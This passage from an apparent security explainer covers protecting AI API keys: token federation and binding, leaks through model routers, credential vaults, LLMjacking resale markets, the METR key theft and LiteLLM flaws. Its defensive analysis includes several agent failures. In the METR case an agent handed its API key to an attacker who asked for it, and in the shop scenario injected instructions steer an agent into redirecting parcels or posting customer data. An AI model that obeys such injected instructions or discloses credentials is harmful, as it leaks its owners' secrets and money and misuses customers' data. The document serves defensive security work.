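The easiest mistake when moving to federation is to leave the old API key in place. Anthropic's software checks for an ordinary API key before it checks for federation settings, so the shop's programs keep using the old key and everything appears to work. Anthropic tells customers to remove the key wherever it is stored, check that the federated credential has taken over, and then delete the key. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a federation setting takes priority over stored keys.

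Anthropic's software tries to renew a token two minutes before it expires. If that fails, it keeps using the old token, but with 30 seconds left, another failure causes an error. An outage at the identity provider can therefore stop a program that would have kept running with a stored key. Anthropic cautions that federation is only as secure as the identity provider that signs the tokens.

### Why expiry doesn't stop a quick thief

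An access token from either company is still a bearer credential, so a thief can use a copy until it expires. Expiry is very effective against someone who finds the token in an old file, but much less effective against someone ready to use it right away.

hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, describes thieves of the waiting kind. The author ran honeypots, decoy servers that exist to attract attackers, and filled them with canary credentials, which are fake secrets that raise an alarm when somebody uses them. Over six days, six machines rented from Google Cloud took 53 AWS canaries and tried to spend them on the cheapest model at Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, within ten seconds of each theft. ai.rud.is (2026), the author's site, records that one group of 19 calls used temporary credentials ten seconds after AWS had issued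 them. AWS refused the calls, but a real credential with permission to run the model would have worked. With an hour-long token, a thief that fast has 3,590 seconds left, and with a ten-minute token, 590.

Binding a token to its holder makes a stolen copy useless. One method uses a client certificate, a file that identifies the program and is paired with a private key that the program never shares. The program proves that it has the key when it opens an encrypted connection. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the certificate in the token, and the server refuses the token on any connection that uses a different certificate.

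Another method, DPoP (short for "demonstrating proof of possession"), needs no certificate. The program creates a public and a private key, and the token contains a fingerprint of the public key. For each request, the program uses the private key to sign a short note containing the time, the HTTP method and the URL. Someone who copies the token from a log can't produce the note without the private key.

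OpenAI does part of this for customers who identify their programs by certificate instead of by a GitHub token. The program presents its certificate to get an access token, and must present an accepted certificate again with each API request. But OpenAI checks the token and the certificate independently, and the token doesn't contain the certificate's fingerprint. If the chat service and the training script each have an accepted certificate, an intruder on the chat server who obtained a copy of the script's token could use it with the chat server's certificate. OpenAI would refuse that request if the token were bound to the script's certificate. An outsider with the token and no certificate should be refused in either case.

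OpenAI also doesn't check lists of revoked certificates during the exchange, so revoking a stolen certificate doesn't by itself stop a thief from using it to get new tokens. Binding doesn't stop an intruder who controls the program's machine, because they can send requests from there, where the private key is. Binding also doesn't protect against prompt injection.

### What happened to secrets in two million prompts

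A secret that a model reads can leak from many more places. The simplest way to let the shop's assistant track parcels would be to paste the courier's API key into its instructions. The chat service would then send the key to the model provider with every question, and the provider might pass it on to other companies.

HD Moore, the chief research officer at the security company Dragos, tested where such secrets go. His team sent nearly two million prompts containing canaries to AI providers between July and November 2026, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* describes the canaries as a one-time web address, a fake login and a real AWS key for an empty account. Each canary appeared in only one prompt, so if somebody opened the address or tried the key, the team knew which prompt that person had seen and which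 model and route it had gone through.

Many of these routes pass through a router, a service that offers hundreds of models at one address and forwards each prompt to a company that hosts the model. The team mapped about 2,000 routes by studying error messages and requests for images. Hundreds of them included a system the team couldn't identify.

Attackers copied prompts from at least three hosting companies. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* dates the earliest breach to mid-July. In the worst breach, attackers took around 200 AWS keys in the second half of October, tested some within hours, and made tens of thousands of requests with them. They also searched the cloud storage and tried to give themselves more access. None of the three companies knew until Dragos told them. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly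 copied real customers' prompts too, since the same systems processed both.

Some leaks happened without a break-in. Resellers in one marketplace could use its ordinary logging features to read and keep customers' prompts. Some US-based providers forwarded prompts to Chinese AI organisations, and one of the planted links turned up in a company's internal chat in China. *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that somebody in China opened one link 24 days after the team sent it.

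The team had marked some prompts for "zero data retention", a setting under which providers promise not to store them, but somebody opened links from those prompts days later. According to Moore, "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". The router may keep its promise while a company further along doesn't. The customer has no contract with that company and may not know it exists.

Two hundred keys out of two million prompts is one in ten thousand, but that isn't a leak rate, because the experiment could detect a leak only when somebody used the bait key. It also doesn't show that every AI provider discloses prompts, and a shop that sends its questions directly to one large provider avoids the resellers. An academic study had already found malicious routers, as *Malicious LLM proxy routers found in the wild* (Cimpanu, 2026) reported in April, so the evidence of danger from intermediaries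 doesn't come only from Dragos's experiment.

OpenRouter, one of the routers, removed three hosting companies, which neither it nor Dragos has named. It also took 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, off its zero-retention list until they pass new checks. It says the breach didn't involve its own systems.

An access token that expires in an hour would have stopped working before some of these thieves tried it. But the courier may only offer keys that never expire, in which case the shop depends on keeping the key out of the prompt. One of Moore's suggestions is a filter that removes known kinds of key before a prompt leaves the company, but it will miss a password that looks like an ordinary word.

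### Letting the agent use a key it never has

The shop can keep the key out of prompts entirely, rather than removing it from each one. In vault-mediated execution, a trusted program outside the agent holds the secrets in a vault. For each outside service, the administrator creates a connector that records the service's address, the credential, and how to attach it. The model and the code it writes have access only to the connector's name.

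When a customer asks about a parcel, the model writes a request to the courier using the connector "courier", without a key. The trusted program checks that the request is going to the courier's address, adds the key, and forwards it. The agent gets the courier's answer. A customer who persuades the agent to print its instructions learns, at worst, that a connector called "courier" exists.

The alternative is to give the agent the secret with a written rule for its use. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tests agents that hold a user's personal data while they operate a web browser and an email program. One of its rules lets them enter the data only on an account's known official domain, not on a subdomain or a lookalike spelling. Cautious wording in the user's request generally reduced leaks but made the agents refuse more legitimate tasks. A program that enforces the rule by comparing the site's address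 with the official domain can avoid this tradeoff.

The same arrangement works for the key to the model itself. NVIDIA's *How do I keep an AI coding agent from leaking my API* (2026) describes the company's product NemoClaw, which runs a coding agent in a sandbox. The agent sends its prompts to a local gateway, and software on the host machine, outside the sandbox, adds the real key. If the shop's sandbox worked this way, an attacker's code could search every environment variable without finding the key.

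Federation can undo this protection if the sandbox has its own identity. Cloud machines can usually request credentials from an internal address, the metadata service, without presenting any secret. If code in the sandbox can reach that address, it could get an identity token and exchange it for an access token. The shop should therefore use federation for the chat service and give the sandbox no identity.

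### A test of one vault

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested these properties on Corvic Security Vault. All five work for Corvic AI, which makes the product. On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments in its sandbox, giving the code a single connector in each: GitHub in one and FRED, an online source of economic data, in the other. They chose 16 probes and wrote down the secure outcome for each in advance.

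Some probes looked for the credential inside the sandbox. They examined 20 environment variables and 12 places where programs often store secrets, and found nothing. Other probes tried to send the credential elsewhere. They called three "echo" services, which return whatever they receive, but none returned a credential. Requests to OpenAI, which had nothing to do with either connector, failed because they had no key. The code also tried the metadata services of Amazon and Google and got no reply within six seconds.

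The researchers also included a request that should succeed, because the other results would mean little if the sandbox had no working connection. The code asked GitHub for details of the logged-in account without supplying a credential, and GitHub answered. All 16 probes had the expected outcome. No secret leaked, but the FRED connector didn't work because the vault sent the key in a header and FRED requires it in the web address.

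The study can't establish how much a vault reduces leaks, because Kenney and colleagues had no comparison group without one and didn't measure leak rates. They also didn't attack a model with prompt injection. Their probes were fixed pieces of code, which can reasonably show what hostile code could reach but not what a misled model would do with its connector. They left out redirects, in which a permitted address sends a request on to another one, and cases where an attacker controls the permitted service. They describe the study as small and say it isn't a certification.

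They scored eight threats before and after adding a vault, using their own judgement to rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two ratings. The risk from secrets pasted into prompts falls from 25 to 4, which seems optimistic, since an engineer who has a vault can still paste a key into a chat. The risk from an over-privileged connector falls only from 20 to 15, because a key that can delete files can still delete them when a vault attaches it. The risk from indirect prompt injection falls from 25 to 12.

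That last figure depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who uses a ticket to try to extract the courier's key will fail, but one who uses it to redirect a parcel may succeed, because the vault will add the key to that request too. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate credentials for reading and writing, human approval for risky actions, and ordinary software that checks each request. For the shop, this software could allow only tracking requests for the customer's own orders.

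Checking a request's destination address isn't enough when outsiders can also use the service at that address. If the shop's agent has a GitHub connector with write access, a hostile instruction could make it post customers' details to a public GitHub page. The request would go to the permitted address with a valid credential, and the attacker could read the page without the key.

The vault also becomes a more valuable target, because it holds every key that the agents no longer have. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* makes the same point about LiteLLM, a gateway that can hold keys for every model provider it connects to. Microsoft (2026) has investigated a break-in at one such gateway. The vault therefore needs its own narrow permissions and should run on a separate machine from the sandbox that runs the agent's code.

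## Stolen, resold and fraudulently obtained access

Thieves want stores of model keys because the access is easy to sell. Security companies use the term LLMjacking for stealing a key or cloud login and running models with it at the owner's expense. The security company Sysdig identified the practice in May 2024, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS*. On AWS, the thief checks whether a stolen key can use Bedrock and whether the customer logs its model calls, then starts running models if there is no log.

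Thieves can check whether a stolen credential gives access to a model at almost no cost. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes thieves who asked a model for an answer with a length of minus one. AWS refuses such a request with "AccessDenied" if the credential has no permission for the model, so any other error meant that it did. The model produced no text, so there was nothing to bill.

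Wiz's *LLMjacking for roleplaying campaign* reports about 75,000 successful model calls made with stolen AWS access over 48 hours in August 2024. Most of the calls apparently served Chub.ai, a site where people chat with fictional characters, and some of the output broke the models' usage policies with sexual or violent material. The intruders had also made up business reasons for needing the models. In October 2024, AWS changed the policy it applies to compromised keys to explicitly block Bedrock.

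### A market for stolen access

By the winter of 2025–26, the trade in illicit access had become specialized. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes an operation that the security company Pillar Security observed through honeypots in December and January. Bots scanned the internet for AI servers that would accept requests from strangers. On average, two to eight hours later, other machines tried placeholder keys on those servers, listed their models and tested the quality of the answers. A website called silver.inc sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60% below the normal price and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal.

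Pillar's honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. Because the targets were decoys, the figure measures attacker activity, not how many companies lost money. It's unclear whether the count includes a separate campaign against servers that connect models to files and databases, which made up 60% of the attack traffic by late January. Much of silver.inc's supply came from servers without any password, where limiting a key's permissions makes no difference.

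Resellers of stolen keys need little skill because free programs such as one-api and new-api spread customers' requests over a pool of keys. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls these services transfer stations. It has handled cases in which attackers added an exposed credential to a transfer station within minutes, and the owner lost nearly a million dollars before stopping them.

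Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), a joint report with Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes one such service, Jet Night. It offers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). Google's researchers identified a supplier of stolen keys to Jet Night. The supplier made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges. The researchers also concluded that Jet Night could only make a profit with stolen keys, but the price alone doesn't prove that, because resellers have other cheap sources. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, lists free trials, unprotected support bots and, sometimes, stolen credit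 cards.

The shop's assistant could be one of those unprotected bots. If it answers anything a visitor types, a reseller can send it other people's programming questions, which it answers using the shop's key. The key's scope doesn't block this, because it has to allow answering questions. The shop can limit the number of questions per visitor and the length of the answers.

Many buyers are developers who want cheap access. Others want answers in bulk for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Two hosting platforms, OpenCode and CommandCode, blamed distillation for break-ins they suffered in October 2026.

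### The October break-ins

Read and McCarthy (2026), writing for Wiz in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, counted those two among nine platforms that disclosed security incidents that month. iTnews later put the number at 15 in *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. The attackers mainly sought environment variables, where the platforms' customers kept the keys their programs load. Read and McCarthy found no single flaw behind all the break-ins.

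Railway, which hosts applications, estimated that an attacker ran up $740,000 in charges on customers' AI keys. The attacker began with a credential that Railway had meant only for build tasks such as pushing software images. An internal system didn't enforce that limit, accepted the credential as a trusted client, and exposed a copy of Railway's source code. There the attacker found a badly configured identity binding, which led to a machine that could decrypt customers' variables.

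Customers can also wrongly assume that deleting a key from a platform cancels it. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Fireworks AI, another of the platforms, warned that it doesn't. If the shop had stored its OpenAI key at Fireworks, it would have to revoke the key at OpenAI.

Wiz followed two companies' stolen keys from one of these break-ins. Within 30 minutes of the theft, somebody tested both with a single request from a home internet address, during a one-minute sweep through several organisations' keys. The request was for Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, and then for Opus 5.5, which worked. For days afterwards the keys received only 14 to 120 calls a day, with calls to the two keys about a minute apart. Read and McCarthy think a single program was checking that both were still valid.

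On the fourth day, the thieves tried one key on a list of models from several companies and looked up its quotas. They then made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, about 90% of which succeeded. The other key had restrictions, which Infobae doesn't specify. A week after the theft, it received about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours from one address, and more than a million succeeded. At list prices, the calls on both keys cost over $100,000, or roughly six cents per successful call. The Jet Night supplier's calls cost the victim nearly two dollars each. The number of calls is therefore a poor guide to the loss, which also depends on the model and the length of each exchange.

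Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that Amazon found a group whose AI agents used stolen keys to steal more. The agents searched for exposed AI applications, took the keys, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool for their own model use. Amazon learned this because the agents sent records of their work to its decoy servers. The records list hundreds of targets, but Amazon says the agents didn't necessarily break into all of them.

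### The METR theft

METR is a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, often before their release. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a rented Amazon machine under a personal account. The researcher had put the agents' dashboard on the public internet behind a Google login. But an AI model had written much of the application, and a flaw in the code silently switched the login off. METR (2026) says the system was open to anyone for several days.

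METR suspects that the attacker found the machine by searching for new websites with names related to AI agents, for example in the public lists of certificates issued to websites. The attacker then asked an agent for the API key it used to call models, and the agent revealed it. The attacker also added an SSH key, a credential for controlling the machine remotely, to be able to return.

Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill. The stolen key worked only for public models. METR keeps credentials for unreleased models, or models without their usual safeguards, behind separate barriers, and this researcher had no access to them. Restricting the key to public models protected the most sensitive models but did not limit how much the attacker could use the public ones.

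METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed. Its evaluations routinely consume large volumes of model output, and its staff were used to odd error messages about rate limits, many of them spurious. The internal dashboard didn't show rate-limited requests to all users. The credits were free, so no budget would run out, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key.

Once staff realised that the extra usage didn't come from an evaluation, they traced it to the personal machine. They revoked the researcher's access, copied the machine's disk for analysis, shut the machine down, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop. An outside security company, Calif, independently validated METR's findings. METR then tightened its rules on putting its credentials on other people's machines and began to review applications before researchers published them. It also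 added spend alerts to keys where possible, removed alerts that staff had learned to ignore, shortened the life of credentials and reduced some permissions.

### A bound on the loss

The most a thief can spend with one credential is

L ≤ min(C, r × p × T)

Here C is the money left under a hard spending cap, r is the most usage per hour that the rate limits allow, and p is the price of a unit of usage. T is the number of hours the credential works after the theft, until it expires or the owner revokes it. Owners usually revoke a key only after they notice a problem, so T is often the time to detection plus a few minutes.

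METR had no cap and the key evidently didn't expire during the theft, so the theft continued until it was detected. The loss averaged about $1,200 an hour over the three weeks (504 hours). At that rate, detection within a day would have cut the loss to about $29,000, and a token that expired after an hour would have cut it to about $1,200, as long as the thief couldn't get another one. These are rough estimates, not strict bounds, because the thief might have gone faster on some days and METR doesn't publish the rate limit.

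A Reddit user reported a smaller case, an $82,314 Gemini bill, in which the thief spent faster. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that the victims were a team of three developers in Mexico, and that the charges came mainly from Google's image and text models over 48 hours. That is about $1,700 an hour, so the thief spent the team's normal monthly budget roughly every six minutes. The table applies the bound to both cases and to the victim of the Jet Night supplier, assuming the supplier spent the nearly $1 million within the eight hours.

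| Theft | Average per hour | Loss with an hour-long token | Loss with a ten-minute token | Time to use up a $5,000 cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR, three weeks | $1,200 | $1,200 | $200 | About 4 hours |
| Gemini team, 48 hours | $1,700 | $1,700 | $290 | About 3 hours |
| Jet Night supplier, 8 hours | $125,000 | $125,000 | $21,000 | About 2 minutes |

The fastest thief can run up a large bill even with a token that expires in ten minutes. A spending cap or a low rate limit is much more useful than expiry alone in that case. If nobody notices the theft, a cap is less effective because a monthly budget resets.

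A short-lived token wouldn't have limited the loss at METR, because the attacker had lasting access to the machine and could have gone back for a new token each time the old one expired. T would have been the time until METR shut the machine down, and the estimated loss would still have been $600,000. Keeping the key out of the agent's reach would have stopped the attacker from getting it by asking the agent, but an attacker who controls the machine can usually still send requests through whatever program holds the key. Only a cap, a lower rate limit or faster detection would have reduced the loss.

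### Keeping the limits out of the thief's hands

The bound also assumes that the thief can't change C or r, which depends on the key's scope. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google's report on a group that obtained model keys, tried to create more and enabled further services in the victims' projects. The group quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. Another attacker avoided rate limits by continually creating and deleting service accounts, since each new account started with a fresh allowance. In several of Mandiant's cases, the intruder switched on AI services that the victim had disabled.

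A company that doesn't use AI can therefore receive a large AI bill if one of its cloud credentials lets the holder enable services. Unit 42 adds that attackers who take over a developer's privileged account can remove billing limits and disable usage alerts. The shop's chat key can't do any of this if it is only allowed to request answers. Only people with separate credentials should be able to raise the project's spending cap.

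Rate limits are less effective when a key works in many regions. One stolen key that Wiz followed could send requests to any Amazon region. The thieves spread their calls around the world, and Amazon throttled only about 6% of them. If a key can run only one model in one region, a thief has a single quota to use up.

A higher cap leaves more room for busy periods but increases the possible loss from theft. If the shop spends $600 a month and sets the cap at $700, a busy week before Christmas could take the assistant offline. A cap of $3,000 avoids that, but a thief could then cost the shop up to $2,400 more than it normally spends. The shop can reduce that loss by also setting an alert well below the cap.

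Most usage alerts react to volume, and thieves know this. Help Net Security reports that one group tested keys with requests too small to trigger victims' alerts. Volume was also a poor signal at METR, where heavy use was normal. In the Wiz cases, a change in where requests came from would have been a better signal. Before the theft, both keys had been used mainly from the hosting platform's own machines, and the test call came from a home connection. An alert for new addresses could have caught that call within half an hour, days before the heavy use began. A network allowlist could have blocked it if the platform used fixed addresses.

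When these limits fail, who pays depends on the provider. Google told the Mexican developers that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials. But after the Railway break-in, AWS and Google began issuing refunds under their fraud policies, according to iTnews. OpenAI and SpaceXAI were reviewing claims one by one, Anthropic was still in discussions, and OpenRouter held customers to its no-refund terms. Railway promised to cover any charges the providers didn't refund.

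### Customers who are not who they claim to be

A person who opens an account under a false name has a valid key, and there is no victim to notice unexpected charges. The problem for the provider is often the number of accounts. Even if each free account has a strict limit, someone with 200 accounts can use 200 times that amount.

Most of the free services Fishbein examined in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* ask only for an email address, which can be disposable. OpenRouter allows 50 free requests a day without a deposit, so 200 accounts would give 10,000 a day. Mistral, a French model developer, had the strictest sign-up check of those services, which also required a verified phone number. A customer who wants the most capable models can instead go through a middleman that accepts cryptocurrency without checking identity and funds an ordinary account at the provider.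 The provider can close the account after detecting abuse, but it can trace the account only to the middleman.

Fishbein also searched for leaked keys in files uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. She and a colleague found 647 keys, about 99.5% of which no longer worked. She infers that providers search VirusTotal for their own keys and revoke them, although the files were old enough that many keys could have expired or been replaced by their owners. Where providers do look for leaks, a false account may give more dependable access than a leaked key.

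Organisation verification makes it harder to get access through extra accounts, because a person must prove their identity before the organisation can use certain models. OpenAI's check, introduced in April 2025, required a government-issued document from a supported country, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under that rule, verifying 200 organisations at once would take 200 people's documents, and a banned customer would need somebody else's document to return. This makes abuse harder, but it doesn't show how much abuse the check prevents.

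For models with strong cyber abilities, some providers go further and approve individual customers. Fishbein notes that leading models can write working exploit code, which takes advantage of a flaw in a program. A company testing its own software and an attacker may ask for such code in the same words, so the wording of a request is a poor basis for deciding whether to allow it. Vetted access relies instead on who is asking. In the formula for effective permission, the provider intersects the existing sets with V, the set of models it has approved for the customer. The customer's administrator cannot add models to V by assigning roles.

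### What identity checks miss

Anyone who steals an approved organisation's key gets the access that organisation was vetted for, which makes approved organisations attractive targets. In May 2026, METR learned from a tip that hackers were trying to get into its systems, apparently for money and perhaps for access to advanced models. They tried stolen passwords, scanned METR's new services and tried to phish its staff, but METR found no sign that they got any non-public data. An approved organisation should keep its keys for restricted models separate from its everyday keys, as METR did before the March theft, and give them the shortest practical lifetimes.

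Some people use somebody else's identity from the start. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes middlemen who hijack identities to resell American models in China. A check that compares a live face with a document may not stop them. Amazon's investigation found a campaign that used real-time deepfake video against the identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges. Amazon doesn't say that the campaign succeeded, and the targets weren't model providers, but a provider that relies on a live video check is exposed to the same technique.

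If a security consultant passes an identity check with a genuine passport and then misuses a model, the check provides only a name, which makes a suspension harder to evade and gives investigators a lead.

These checks also shut out people who would do no harm. A developer may have no document from a supported country, and an independent security researcher may have no employer to vouch for them. One independent researcher reported a serious flaw in one of METR's public databases and received a reward. If vetted access goes mainly to large companies, such researchers will have weaker tools than some of the attackers they are trying to anticipate.

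Regional bans exclude many more developers. The blogger gogoduck912 writes that OpenAI barred API access from mainland China in July 2024, and that Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. The same blogger writes that most Chinese developers can't get an international credit card, though a personal blog is not a strong source. There may be good reasons for the bans, but they send legitimate developers to the same resellers that buy stolen keys. Unit 42 warns that those resellers may substitute a weaker model for the one a developer paid for, and may search the developer's prompts for more secrets to steal.

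## Code execution in inference servers, gateways and agents

Scopes, spending caps and identity checks apply to requests that arrive with a credential. An attacker who can run commands on a machine that handles those requests can bypass these controls, because the machine usually holds the credentials. This can happen on the server that runs the model, on the gateway between applications and model providers, or in the sandbox where an agent runs its programs. Access control on a server mainly limits who can reach a flaw in the software, while in a sandbox, where the attacker's code may already be running, it limits what that code can do.

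### Model servers without a login

If the shop stops paying a provider and runs an open model on its own computer, it loses the provider's key check and has to supply its own. It might use Ollama, a free program for running models on a single machine, or vLLM, which suits a service with many simultaneous users. Ollama's local interface doesn't require a login, but by default it accepts requests only from programs on the same computer. The risk begins when an engineer changes that setting so that the chat service can connect from another machine, and the new address is also open to the internet. vLLM requires a key only if the operator sets one.

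Ollama accepts requests to download, copy and delete models at the same address as questions, so a stranger who finds an open server can delete or replace the assistant's model as well as use it for free. The shop can put a web server in front of Ollama that checks a key and forwards only questions. It also has to block direct connections to Ollama, or callers can skip the check. It shouldn't count on going unnoticed in the meantime, because attackers tested Pillar Security's decoy servers within hours of finding them.

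A login also matters because inference servers are complicated programs, and a mistake in how one reads its callers' data can let a caller run commands on it. Requiring a key limits who can exploit the mistake to people who hold a key, rather than everybody who can reach the address, though it doesn't correct the mistake. For the shop, that might mean one program instead of the whole internet.

But the shop's chat service passes on text and perhaps pictures from customers under its own valid key. If the flaw is in how the server reads a picture, any customer can reach it despite the key check. The shop can limit the damage by running the server under an account that can read only the model's files, on a machine with no other keys.

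Flaws in the login code are worse, because that code has to process requests from people who haven't logged in yet.

### Flaws in LiteLLM's key check

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives a company's programs one address for many model providers. The shop would issue LiteLLM keys to its own programs and keep the providers' keys on the gateway. LiteLLM has had flaws both in its login and in features that require a login.

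*Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes two flaws that an attacker needed a valid key to exploit. In the first, LiteLLM didn't check the caller's role on requests to change the gateway's configuration, so anyone with a LiteLLM key could change it. Doing so could let them read files, take over an administrator's account or run their own code on the gateway. If the shop had given its chat service a key for calling one model, a thief with that key might have ended up controlling the gateway and every provider key on it. Intersecting a key's scopes with its owner's roles protects only the requests on which the software does it. LiteLLM now requires the administrator role to change the configuration.

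The second concerned passwords, which LiteLLM stored as hashes and in some cases as plain text. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that should be of little use to a thief, but LiteLLM included the hashes in some responses to any logged-in user, and its login page accepted a hash in place of the password.

The third flaw in the same disclosure could be exploited without a key, but only on gateways whose operators had turned on login by JSON Web Token, the kind of signed statement that federation uses. To save time, LiteLLM cached each login result under the first 20 characters of the token. Tokens signed by the same method start with the same characters, so an attacker could use a forged token to get into another user's session. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this kind of shortcut. LiteLLM now uses a hash of the whole token.

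A later flaw was in the key check, which every gateway uses. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-42208*, LiteLLM put the caller's key directly into the text of a database query, so a specially written "key" could change the query. An attacker with no valid key could read the gateway's database and might be able to alter it. This is SQL injection, the older, preventable attack that David C compared with prompt injection. Dholakia and Jaffer say the practical impact depends on who can reach the gateway and what its database account is allowed to do. They advise operators whose gateway was open to an untrusted network to review the database's query history.

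*PYSEC-2026-388* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes a flaw in how LiteLLM checked permissions. The check worked out which function a caller wanted partly from the Host header, in which the caller names the site it is contacting, but the code that carried out the request didn't rely on that header. A false Host header could therefore make a request for a protected management function look harmless to the check. OSV rates the flaw 9.5 out of 10 but states, without giving figures, that most deployments are safe because many companies put another web server or a filtering service in front of LiteLLM that rejects false headers.

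Two more flaws affected the gateway's connections to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets models use outside programs. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12773* attributes one to mishandled errors, which could let a request through after its key was rejected. Rapid7 (2026) describes the other, in which a made-up header caused LiteLLM to assign an empty identity after a failed key check and continue with the request. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of denying access by default, a failed check should end the request.

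| Flaw | Valid key needed | Other condition | Possible gain | Fixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No role check on configuration changes (CVE-2026-35029) | Yes | None | Control of the gateway, including running code | 1.83.0 |
| Password hashes in responses (GHSA-69x8-hrgq-fjj8) | Yes | None | Another user's account | 1.83.0 |
| Shared login memory (CVE-2026-35030) | No | Token login switched on | Another user's session | 1.83.0 |
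| Database query in the key check (CVE-2026-42208) | No | Certain kinds of request | Database contents, including credentials | 1.83.7 |
| False Host label (PYSEC-2026-388) | No | No layer in front that checks the label | Management functions | 1.84.0 |
| Mishandled errors for tools (CVE-2026-12773) | No | Tool server set to accept all keys | That tool server | 1.81.16 |
| Empty identity for tools (CVE-2026-59822) | No | Request through the MCP endpoint | Tools behind the gateway | 1.84.0 |

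Five of the seven flaws needed no key, so narrowing the gateway's keys would not have stopped most of them. Other restrictions helped more. An operator who had listed which keys could use each tool server was safe from the flaw that Red Hat describes. If the gateway accepted connections only from the company's own machines, outsiders could not have reached any of the flaws, though an intruder already inside the network could still have used them.

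### The compromised LiteLLM package

In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP inserted malicious code into LiteLLM. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a popular program that scans software for known weaknesses. On 19 March the group used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. LiteLLM's build pipeline, which automatically tests and publishes new versions, installed it. The malicious scanner could read the pipeline's environment, which contained the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. On 24 March the group used that token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

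PyPI accepted the uploads because the token was valid. Companies then downloaded the package and ran it on their own machines, so the attackers needed no key for this step. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code looked for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that manages groups of servers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. If the attackers then used a stolen model key, the provider would receive a permitted request with a valid credential.

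The malicious code didn't come in through the gateway's login, so fixing the login flaws would not have helped. The code would have worked even on a gateway that accepted no outside connections, as long as the machine could send data out. A gateway needs to contact only a few providers, so a list of permitted outgoing addresses could have blocked the theft. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, adds that installing version 1.82.8 was enough to run the malicious code, whereas 1.82.7 ran it only when a program loaded the gateway component. A build machine that installed 1.82.8 just to run tests could therefore lose its secrets without anyone starting the gateway.

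LiteLLM reports that the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes between the first upload and the quarantine, and counts more than 119,000 downloads. The longer figure fits the download count better. At PyPI's normal rate of about 1,700 copies of LiteLLM a minute, there would be only about 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes, even if every machine requested the newest version. In 152 minutes there would be about 258,000, and 119,000 is 46% of that, which agrees with PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of installs take the newest version. This isn't conclusive, because demand varies over a day. The download count also includes repeated installs by the same company. A company searching its logs should use the wider window that LiteLLM recommends, from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC.

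Months later, the security company Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data and traced 118,829 of its 433,909 files, about 27%, to 2,488 corporate domains. Some of the other files contain passwords and cloud credentials but nothing that identifies their owner, so a company may have lost secrets without appearing on any list of victims. CloudSEK, another security company, counted a similar number of organisations but stressed that these were exposures, not confirmed breaches. At least one company has confirmed a breach. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, may have lost sensitive company and user data.

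24tv.ua's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont as saying that some of the stolen keys still worked almost five months after the theft, although affected organisations had publicly claimed to have replaced all of them. Tokens that expired after an hour would have stopped working long before anyone opened the archive in August.

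### What would have contained the package attack

Least privilege in the build pipeline might have stopped the attack before it reached LiteLLM's users. A vulnerability scanner such as Trivy needs access to the code but not to a publishing token. If LiteLLM had run Trivy in a separate job without the token, the compromised scanner would have had access to fewer credentials. LiteLLM's new pipeline uses isolated environments and keeps the release step more separate. LiteLLM and Veria Labs, an outside auditor, also checked the previous 20 versions and found no sign of tampering.

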